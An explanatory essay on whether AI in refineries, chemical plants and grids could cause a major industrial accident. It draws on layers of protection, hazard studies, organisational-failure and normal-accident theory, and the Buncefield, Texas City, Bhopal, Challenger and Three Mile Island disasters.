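# Could AI cause a large-scale industrial accident? Organisational failure, automation complacency and the lessons of past disasters

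## How a hazardous plant is controlled and protected, and where AI enters

A major industrial accident is a fire, explosion, toxic release or loss of an essential service that kills many people or does widespread damage. Refineries, chemical works, fuel depots, nuclear plants and power grids can all have one, and engineers have spent decades developing equipment and procedures to prevent it. Companies are now adding machine-learned software to these plants, including models that predict when a pump will fail, programs that adjust valves and language models that draft procedures. Whether this software could cause a major accident depends a good deal on what safeguards already keep a small fault from becoming a disaster, and on which parts of the plant the software can affect.

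*Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), the European law on sites that hold dangerous substances, defines a major accident as an event such as a major emission, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at a site and seriously endangers health or the environment, on or off the site. The thresholds for notifying the European Commission of an accident are low. One death is enough, as are six workers in hospital for a day, or 1,000 person-hours without water, electricity, gas or telephone. An accident can therefore enter the Commission's records and still be far smaller than the ones people have in mind when they worry about AI. A blackout that involves no dangerous substance falls outside the directive, even though it can do as much harm as a fire and the same families of controllers run both grids and refineries.

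### A vessel filling too high

Suppose a pipeline is feeding liquid into a closed vessel and the level rises above its set value. Normally the basic control system corrects this. A sensor measures the level, and a controller compares the reading with the set value and closes the inlet valve a little. The system makes corrections like this all day without anyone paying attention.

If the valve jams or the controller malfunctions, the level keeps rising until it reaches an alarm. An operator in the control room then has some minutes to work out what is wrong and stop the flow. In *Control systems*, the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, sensibly counts the operator as part of the control system. If the operator does nothing or does the wrong thing, the level reaches a higher limit and the safety instrumented system acts. It has its own sensor, logic and valve, and it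 shuts off the inlet without anyone's approval.

If that also fails, pressure builds in the vessel until a relief device opens and sends the contents somewhere less dangerous, such as a flare. The device contains no software and is usually a spring-loaded valve or a disc made to burst at a known pressure. If liquid still escapes, a wall around the vessel, called a bund, holds it. The emergency response then relies on gas detectors, firewater, foam and evacuation. These last measures can only limit an accident that has already happened.

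Each barrier that can stop a process upset without help from the others is a layer of protection. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate the remaining risk by combining each layer's chance of failure. The estimate is reliable only if the layers really are independent. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined analyses of this kind for fuel tanks.

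At the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005, the safeguards were not all separate, and several did not work. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which the British safety and environment regulators jointly oversee major-hazard sites, reconstructs the night. On the Saturday evening a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, and the control-room screen kept showing a constant level while the tank filled. The tank had three level alarms, but all of them relied on the stuck gauge, so none could sound. Control-room staff habitually relied on the alarms, and the supervisor had no other prompt to act.

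An independent high-level switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the pipeline valves by itself, but it was inoperable. The switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, and the contractors who installed it seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. By 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, petrol was running into the open air through the vents in the tank roof, which do roughly the same job as a relief valve on a pressure vessel.

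A vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers noticed it and told the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. The fire burned for five days, and fuel and firefighting liquid leaked through the bunds and into the groundwater. Nobody died, which the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) attributes to the explosion happening early on a Sunday, when very few people were on site. It reports 43 minor injuries and about 2,000 people evacuated.

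Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that, after the accident, the official investigation board wanted independent, automatic overfill protection so that safety would no longer depend on an operator responding to an alarm. Tank 912 nominally already had a switch of this kind.

### Finding the weak points beforehand

A hazard study is meant to find such weaknesses before they cause an accident. In the usual form, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team examines the plant one section at a time and asks how each quantity could depart from what was intended, such as more flow, less flow, reverse flow or too high a level. For every deviation, the team lists the causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. For too high a level in a tank like 912, the team would list a stuck gauge as one cause and three alarms as safeguards, and someone should then ask whether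 the alarms rely on the same gauge.

United States law requires this study for processes with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires a team with engineering and operating expertise, including someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the study method. The team must consider past incidents, human factors and what happens when the controls themselves fail. A team must revisit the study at least every five years because plants change. At Buncefield, for instance, throughput had risen before the accident, and staff had become less able to track incoming fuel.

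Management of change covers the time between studies. Before a company alters equipment, chemicals, technology or procedures, it must set out the technical basis for the change, its effects on safety and operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. Workers whose jobs the change affects need training before the altered part starts up.

The Buncefield switch shows why design changes need review. It was new in July 2004. The manufacturer had changed the design in a way that made the padlock critical, and did not tell the people who would install and use it. The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that a rigorous review of the change could have removed the fault early. Replacing one switch with another also looks trivial, and the American rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification.

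That exemption is hard to apply to software. When a vendor retrains a model, its name and screens stay the same, but it may behave differently in conditions that nobody tested. The trade-press article *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* (Shah, 2026) recommends treating any AI deployment as a formal change, with a hazard assessment and consultation of the affected workers both before and after launch.

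All of this belongs to process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases, such as those an overfilled tank can cause. Personal safety concerns accidents such as a worker slipping on a wet stair and breaking a wrist. Confusing the two had serious consequences at BP. In March 2005 an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which former US Secretary of State James Baker chaired, found that BP had significantly improved personal safety but had mistaken its falling injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable too.

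It is easy to mistake a low injury rate for a low risk of explosion, because slips and falls are common enough to count every month and explosions are not. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel noted that nobody tracked or compared process safety data across companies as they did injury data, and that a long period without a process accident may make people complacent. If a plant installs AI and then has a few years without a process accident, or fewer minor injuries, its operators have learned little about the chance of an explosion.

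### Where AI enters

Operational technology means the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to the office systems that handle email and invoices. Engineers commonly organise it using the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0 (the instruments on the pipework) to 5 (the corporate network).

The most useful official guide to AI on this ladder is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary. The table lists the guide's examples of AI beside the parts of a plant with a filling tank.

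| Purdue level | What sits there | In the case of the tank | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Level gauge, inlet valve | Data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that moves the valve | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping to a known safe state |
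| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Level display and alarms | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the archive of plant data | Records of past deliveries and gauge readings | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Delivery schedules, work orders | Language models and AI agents for office workflow; analysis of plant data together with business data |

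Predictive models, trained on sensor readings to forecast or classify, generally run near the equipment at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are mostly used at levels 4 and 5 and work on data exported from the plant. CISA favours keeping roughly this arrangement. It advises pushing data out of the plant network so that the AI system needs no standing connection back in, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

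The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it shows where the agencies expect AI to be used but doesn't measure how much is in use. "AI" also has a broad meaning in this field. CISA counts some conventional rule-based automation, including certain safety instrumented systems, as AI that does not learn, and notes that infrastructure engineers have used machine learning and statistical models for many years. Language models and the agents built on them are more recent.

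The levels also leave out how much authority the software has. A model at level 2 may only colour a warning on a screen, or it may move a valve. When considering accidents, it is more helpful to sort AI by what it does, and there are three main roles.

An AI system can advise an operator, who still makes the decisions. A model might detect that a tank's level reading has stayed flat for ten minutes while petrol is still flowing in, and flag the gauge as suspect. Such a warning would have been very useful at Buncefield, though a few lines of ordinary code could do the same. The model can fail to detect a problem that the operator, who has come to rely on it, also misses, or it can raise so many false alarms that people stop looking. CISA lists both dangers, along with the loss of the manual skills that staff need when the system is down. Models can also drift, becoming less accurate as the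 plant moves away from the conditions in the training data.

An AI system can control the process directly, with a learned controller sending its output to the equipment, as one has on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan. This leaves people less time to catch an error, and CISA urges caution with such "active" systems because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. It advises operators to limit AI control that has no human in the loop and to keep a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Some control loops also need a response faster than an AI system can give.

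Finally, an AI system can do engineering work, such as writing controller code, drafting operating procedures, planning maintenance and sorting change requests. Shah describes agents that link incident reports, inspections and change requests to reveal patterns people would otherwise overlook. CISA tells plant owners to expect devices with built-in AI for "engineering and modifying control". This role gets less attention than direct control, probably because it looks like office work. The Purdue levels are misleading here, because a language model on the business network can introduce errors into the plant without being connected to any valve. If it drafts a maintenance instruction that leaves out the padlock for a switch, and a tired engineer signs it, the error reaches the plant and can go unnoticed until the switch has to work.

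The roles overlap in practice. A system whose advice operators always accept is in effect controlling the plant, and one that rewrites control logic while the plant is running is doing both engineering and control.

People hold four broad views on how AI affects the risk of a major accident. The first is that organisations cause industrial disasters through cost-cutting, poor maintenance and ignored warnings, whatever the technology. The second is that sufficiently complex and tightly connected systems will occasionally fail however well people run them, and that AI adds to the complexity. The third is that AI introduces new kinds of failure that existing safeguards were not designed to catch. The fourth is that those safeguards can contain an AI component as they contain any other unreliable part, and that AI may prevent more accidents than it causes. Many people hold more than one of these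 views. The views differ mainly on whether protective layers stay independent once AI is among them, whether people can supervise a plant that mostly runs itself, and how reassuring the record so far is.

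## The view that organisations cause industrial disasters, whatever the technology

Valves stick and gauges give wrong readings at large plants all the time, and very few of these faults kill anyone. People who hold the organisational view argue that when an ordinary fault gets past every safeguard, it is because the company has been weakening those safeguards for years, usually to save money or keep to a schedule, and has got used to the warning signs. They think the equipment determines little beyond where the accident begins. On this view, a refinery with neglected instruments and exhausted operators will probably have an accident whether or not it buys an AI system, though if it does buy one, AI will be involved in some way.

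The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) worked on roughly this basis when it investigated the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) follows the model of the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. That inquiry had complained that investigators too often stop once they have found the part that broke and the person closest to it. The company then repairs the part, retrains or replaces the person, and believes it has solved the problem.

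### How warnings lose their force

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, developed the first full theory of this view in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), after studying more than eighty official reports on British accidents. In his account, a disaster begins long before the accident, when people hold reasonable beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions that fit. During what he called the incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate and nobody puts them together. For example, one person knows about a leak and another about a missed inspection, but they work for different firms. A more obvious hazard takes up everyone's attention. Outsiders complain, and the professionals assume that they don't understand. Finally an event, perhaps a small one, reveals the problems that have built up.

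One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where in October 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a village school and houses and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, the local council had written to the National Coal Board about the waste behind the school. Nearly all of the Board's many safety rules were about men working underground.

The engineers in Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) noticed the warning signs, measured them and recorded them, whereas the people Turner studied mostly missed them. Vaughan, an American sociologist, studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas reached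 one of the rings and eroded it, which the design did not allow for. The engineers sensibly ran tests, which suggested that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal. For that reason, and because there was a second ring behind it, they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with erosion inside the tested range, which seemed to confirm their judgement. In 1985 gas burned through a primary ring and damaged its backup, but the flights continued.

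Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard becomes acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. She found that managers had followed NASA's procedures at almost every step, though she had expected to find that they had knowingly risked lives. According to Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, this normalisation had reversed the burden of proof by the eve of the launch. When engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching in freezing weather, they found that they had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas previously somebody would have had to prove it safe.

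Neither Turner nor Vaughan fully explains why practice drifts towards danger rather than towards too much caution. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, proposed an answer in his 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured everyday work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, staff look for easier ways to do it, and both pressures move it towards the accident boundary. Safety campaigns push it back for as long as they last.

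People notice when money or time is running out, but they can't usually see how close they are to an accident. Rasmussen argued that layers of protection make the danger even harder to see. An operator who ignores one alarm at a plant with five safeguards sees no consequence, because four remain. Whether the shortcut is safe depends on which other safeguards people elsewhere in the plant have already bypassed, and the operator can't know that.

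### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The tower that overflowed at Texas City was 170 feet tall and separated a light, flammable hydrocarbon mixture called raffinate. In normal operation, only the bottom few feet held liquid. The tower's level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the lowest nine feet, and operators had no working instrument to measure the level above that.

The night shift began filling the tower after a month of maintenance. The written procedure called for a level reading of 50 per cent, but the crew filled to 99 per cent. Crews usually did this because the level tended to drop during a startup, and losing it could damage the furnace. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the incident. A second, separate alarm, set slightly higher, failed to sound, and nobody noticed. The liquid was by then at about 13 feet, four feet above the top of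 the transmitter's range. The operator who filled the tower left about an hour before the end of his shift, and the control-room log had a single line about the filling.

At a morning meeting the shift director and others understood that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks for the product seemed to be full. Nobody told the operators. After a further misunderstanding about which product to hold back, the day control-room operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. Feed resumed at 9:51. According to CSB, these were the readings on his screen and the levels that investigators later calculated:

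| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The reading fell because the transmitter measured the level from the liquid's buoyancy. With the instrument fully submerged, warming made the liquid less dense, which registered as a lower level. The false reading matched what the operator expected from experience, that the level would fall as the tower warmed up. A sight glass on the tower would have let someone check the level by eye, but residue had made it unreadable for several years. A flow meter wrongly showed liquid leaving, and the screen that displayed the outflow did not show the inflow. The one supervisor on the shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and no one with his experience took over.

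At 12:42 the operator, worried about the lack of outflow, began opening the bottom valve. This was the right correction, but it made things worse at first. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in, so the contents boiled and swelled. At about 1:14 they spilled over the top. The relief valves opened for six minutes and sent about 51,900 gallons towards a drum with a tall stack that vented directly into the air. Witnesses saw a geyser about 20 feet high at the top of the stack. The vapour was most likely ignited by an idling diesel pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around office trailers, the nearest trailer being 121 feet from the drum. None of the contractors in the area was involved in the startup.

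BP's final report treated staff's failure to follow procedures as a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). The company disciplined supervisors and hourly workers, and EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* reported that it fired several of them. The CSB accepted that the crew had made errors, but quoted the safety engineer Trevor Kletz's remark that blaming accidents on human failing is like blaming falls on gravity.

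To find out how unusual the crew's behaviour had been, its investigators checked the computer records of the unit's 19 startups over the previous five years, including the last. In most of them, operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range. The level had passed the high-alarm setting 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total. Level and pressure had both stayed within limits in only one of the 19 startups. Management had not investigated any of the earlier startups, or eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. This is a cruder normalisation of deviance than NASA's, since the shuttle engineers at least analysed each anomaly before they accepted it.

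Many of the weaknesses stemmed from decisions about money. BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 per cent in 1999 and another 25 per cent in 2005, while much of the refinery was in disrepair. The central training department had shrunk from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator to practise startups on. An internal assessment had recommended a second control-room operator for every startup of this unit, but nobody assigned one. The crew had probably worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. A flare, unlike the stack, could have burned off the vapour safely. The federal safety regulator, OSHA, had cited a similar stack as unsafe in 1992 but then withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment. BP's engineers proposed a flare in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

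A low injury rate reassured BP's managers, but it counted a death the same as a sprain. BP based bonuses and campaigns on the same rate. The regulator also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on workplaces where they were high, and so paid less attention to rare, large accidents. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that "people can forget to be afraid" when they come to rely on how things were done before.

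### Bhopal, 2–3 December 1984

Unlike the busy plant at Texas City, the pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, was losing money and running well below capacity. It belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide and stored methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts violently with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank that held about 40 tonnes of it. The tank heated up, the pressure rose, and a cloud of gas drifted over the surrounding neighbourhoods while people slept. Several thousand people died by official counts, and estimates that include deaths in later years are several times higher.

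The plant had equipment for this situation, but very little of it was working. A refrigeration unit would have slowed the reaction by keeping the tank cold, but managers had shut it down months earlier. A scrubber to neutralise escaping gas was on standby. The flare tower was out of use because a section of its pipe was missing. Water sprays did not reach high enough to knock down the gas. The company had also cut the crew on the unit and reduced its training. Rasmussen used Bhopal as an example of systematic drift under cost pressure, rather than of independent failures that happened to coincide.

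How the water got in is still in dispute. Workers and Indian investigators thought it came from routine pipe-washing, and that it ran through leaking valves to the tank because nobody had fitted the metal disc that should have isolated the pipe. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant who investigated for Union Carbide, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose directly to the tank. The two accounts differ greatly over who is to blame, but this matters less for the organisational view, since the same safeguards were out of service in both. Even in perfect condition, though, the scrubber and flare might have failed to contain the release, because they were designed for much smaller ones. The disaster therefore also depended on what the company had chosen to store, and how much.

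### Why nobody acted

A fair amount of bad news reached senior people at Texas City in writing. The CSB lists a 2002 study's warning of a major incident at the site, a 2003 audit's finding that the infrastructure and assets were in poor condition, and a key risk for 2005 that read "Texas City kills someone". The common view that bad news does not travel upwards in organisations like these is partly right, since some workers were afraid to report problems and incidents often went unexamined. But the usual response to the warnings that senior people did receive was, in the CSB's phrase, "too little, too late". A company that wants to avoid this has to decide what work will stop when a warning is given, as well as who will receive the warning.

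Budgets help to explain the weak response. A cut in training appears in the accounts as a saving that year, but the added risk doesn't appear at all, and the manager who made the cut may have left before any resulting explosion. The injury rate made this worse because managers could see it improve while the plant deteriorated.

Past success is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose that every startup of the Texas City tower carried the same independent chance of an explosion, *p*. The chance of 18 startups in a row without one is then (1 − *p*)^18, which falls below 5 per cent only when *p* is above about 15 per cent. So the 18 startups before the last could not rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a one-in-seven chance of disaster every time. For the 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 12 per cent. Nobody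 would knowingly run a refinery or a space programme at such odds, but a clean record makes the risk seem much lower to the operator.

### The argument applied to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply a strong form of this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and the title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry.) They argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known and that organisations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, so the disasters were not freak accidents.

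Their paper sets out six "unlearned lessons". Organisations misjudge risk, reward growth over caution, always work in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to whoever operates it. They find each of these in AI companies, where good benchmark scores are mistaken for safety, reviewers cannot veto a release, and firms ship trial versions that others then use as infrastructure. In one of their examples, a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank revealed a weakness to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

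Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself or locate the danger in hypothetical future inventions. They think such questions draw attention away from how parts interact in particular, real systems. This seems right for much of what plants are now installing. A model that predicts pump failures can't hurt anyone until a company connects it to something, comes to rely on it and perhaps cuts some of its maintenance staff. But the view is too strong as a general rule. Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" to include incentives, procurement and cultural beliefs, and a definition that broad makes it unsurprising that the risk turns out to be organisational.

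They also recommend designing hazards out where possible, which only makes sense if the technology matters. Better management would have made the Bhopal plant safer, but that accident could not have happened without a large tank of methyl isocyanate. Likewise, if a learned component behaves in ways its operators can't predict, the problem lies partly in the component, and a good organisation would want to know about it.

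Their positive example, site reliability engineering, is more useful to a plant manager than their taxonomy. Large technology companies use this discipline to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and once a service has used up this "error budget", the company can hold back new launches until it recovers. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit themselves before the pressure to launch arrives, and because the rule is deliberately hard to override. Texas City had rules that looked similar. Its startup procedure required adequate staffing and the correction of unsafe conditions, but a trainee initialled both steps as complete because his supervisor told him to.

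Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms of failure from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX: production pressure, false assurance from past success, the loss of safety information between departments, and regulators who grow too close to the firms they regulate. They think all four are now at work together in the companies that build the most advanced AI. Each release that passes without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next, and the companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies. Researchers have left several of these companies, saying they put products before safety. A company can complete every safety process and still become less safe, because production pressure changes those processes too.

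None of this is directly about refineries, but a refinery that buys an AI model depends on the developer's working habits as well as its own. The supplier of the Buncefield switch had changed the design without telling the people who would use it. A model supplier under pressure to release could also make a change without telling users, and it would be much harder to see from outside.

On the organisational view, the greatest danger from AI within the plant will come from the savings it seems to justify. After the Texas City explosion, the CSB asked OSHA to require a formal safety review of organisational changes such as staff reductions and budget cuts, as it already does for changes of equipment. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that 25 of its 26 recommendations had closed successfully by March 2025, and that this was the one still open.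 An American refinery that installs an AI adviser must review the software as a change of technology. But if it removes a control-room operator a year later because the software seems to be doing well, the federal rule does not specifically require a review of that decision.

The same reasoning casts doubt on whether AI would prevent such disasters. Software that compared the liquid entering the Texas City tower with the liquid leaving it could have detected the overfill hours before the explosion. But one high-level alarm was already on throughout, and operators in that unit routinely let the liquid rise above the level that triggered it. Whether another warning would have helped depends on how the crew had learned to respond to warnings.

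### Hindsight and the missing comparison

Warnings are easier to recognise after an accident. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people short accounts of obscure historical events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as having been more likely than people who hadn't been told. An investigator who reads the files on a tower after it exploded also knows the outcome. The warning "Texas City kills someone" now looks prophetic, but any large refinery keeps a list of alarming risks, most of which never happen.

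This objection weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. The startup records, the broken sight glass and the training figures all existed before the accident, and an outsider could have recognised bad practice in them in 2004. Hindsight mainly affects the further claim that bad practice made an accident inevitable. Turner's idea of an incubation period is especially open to this objection, because nobody can identify such a period until a disaster has ended it.

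The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Turner, Vaughan and the CSB all studied organisations that had already failed. If most companies cut budgets, tolerate broken gauges and ignore a few audits, then finding these things at every disaster is weak evidence that they cause disasters. A similar problem arose the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers and managers discussed temperature by looking at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission later added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63 degrees Fahrenheit or below had shown damage, against three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. The pattern appeared only when the undamaged flights were included, and research on organisational disasters usually leaves out the organisations that avoided them.

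The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found significant process safety problems at all five of the company's American refineries, though only one had exploded. It also suspected that other companies had similar deficiencies. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every sector it covered, from oil and gas to aviation and rail. They take this as a sign that the process is general. That may well be true, but a condition present everywhere can't explain why one plant explodes and another doesn't.

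A proper comparison would score the organisations running many similar plants, then track which plants had major accidents. Such accidents are so rare that this would take a long time. Researchers have done it for ordinary injuries, and a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that workplaces with a better safety climate tend to have fewer of them. That result may not carry over to major accidents, since BP misjudged its own risk by relying on injury rates.

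Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because the records were good, and acknowledge that these show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The evidence from AI laboratories is consistent with drift, they write, but "consistency is not proof", since a company that rewrites its safety policy may simply have learned something. They propose testing whether companies' policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. Nobody has yet run this test. A similar one for a plant with an AI system would examine whether alarm limits, staffing and manual checks change after new evidence about the software's errors, or only after the annual budget is set.

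## The view that complex systems will fail and AI makes them more complex

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain plants will occasionally have a serious accident even if everyone does their job well, because their parts can affect one another in more ways than anybody can foresee. In his view, a company with enough money, honesty and attention still could not be sure of avoiding such accidents. He called them normal accidents, or system accidents. By "normal" he meant that the possibility is built into the system, and such accidents may still be very rare.

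### Complexity and coupling

The argument starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, which Perrow states as fact in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory. Equipment, procedures, supplies and operators all fail sometimes. Companies therefore add backups and alarms, which deal with most single faults. But occasionally two or more small faults coincide and interact in a way no designer expected. The combination gets past the safeguards and confuses the operators, and if its effects spread quickly, it can bring down the whole system.

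A plant with 1,000 parts has about half a million pairs of parts and 166 million sets of three, too many for anyone to check in advance for dangerous interactions. In most of these combinations the parts can't affect one another, but a hazard study team usually works through one deviation at a time and has no practical way of finding the few that matter.

Two properties determine how exposed a system is. The first is interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. It is high where parts share a connection or feed back on one another, or where operators can only observe them indirectly. Chemical plants, for example, often use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but links the two stages, as the heat exchanger did at Texas City. Perrow called the opposite kind of system "linear".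 An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

Tight coupling means there is little slack. Steps must follow in a fixed order, delays are impossible, and nobody can substitute one part or method for another unless the designers provided for it. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, since people can understand why it is failing and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a mistake a week later.

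Perrow arranged technologies on a chart by these two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools | Universities, research firms |

Charles Perrow expected system accidents in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. He thought society should redesign such a technology, scale it back or give it up if the possible catastrophe was large enough.

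### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Perrow developed the theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its reactor had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core, and the secondary circuit used that heat to make steam for the turbine. Ohio University's *Book Review*, written for a course that used Perrow's book, describes the failures in order.

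The pumps on the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal and caused a false control signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves closed during maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators. They found the closed valves eight minutes later.

The primary circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened to let out some coolant. When the pressure had fallen far enough, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the system had sent the signal. Operators took the light to mean that the valve was closed, because the panel had no light for the valve's actual position. About 32,000 gallons of coolant, a third of the total, escaped over 140 minutes.

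These four failures happened within the first 13 seconds. As the pressure dropped, water in the primary circuit began turning to steam, and pumps started injecting cold water to protect the core. The instruments suggested that the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to absorb shocks, was filling with water. Operators had learned in training to protect the pipes by preventing this, so they cut back the injection. But the core had too little water, and more than half of it melted. Perrow thought the whole core could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

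Perrow argued that the crew could easily have handled any of the four failures alone. But the industry had more warning of the combination than the crew did. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the injection. That plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and the operators discovered the open valve before it damaged the core. Perrow's 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* reports that engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wanted to warn every plant with this equipment. Their memo spent months in the company's customer services division. When someone eventually asked a manager there about it at the water cooler, he replied that there was no problem, without making clear which problem he meant, and the warning went out only after the accident at Three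 Mile Island.

The Three Mile Island accident could easily be one of Barry Turner's cases. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that it was not, and that management failures explain it. An account published by the National Academies blames awkward machinery, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and regulation that had lulled management into neglecting its own responsibilities. Perrow answered that American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and that only in hindsight could anyone pick out the one that mattered. This is a fair defence of a busy manager, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody could have prevented the accident, since by Perrow's own account three of the four failures had happened before.

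### Why trying harder may not help

Perrow argued that adding a safeguard after an accident can create new kinds of accident. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a simpler case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. The builders had put a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature. It broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take risks, as the second O-ring did before the Challenger launch.

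Better management is also a difficult remedy, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. In a tightly coupled plant, a disturbance spreads fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to make the decisions and everyone else needs to follow promptly. In a complex plant, the people closest to the equipment are the most likely to understand a strange combination of faults, so they need the freedom to depart from procedure. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and the only clear solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make the plant less efficient.

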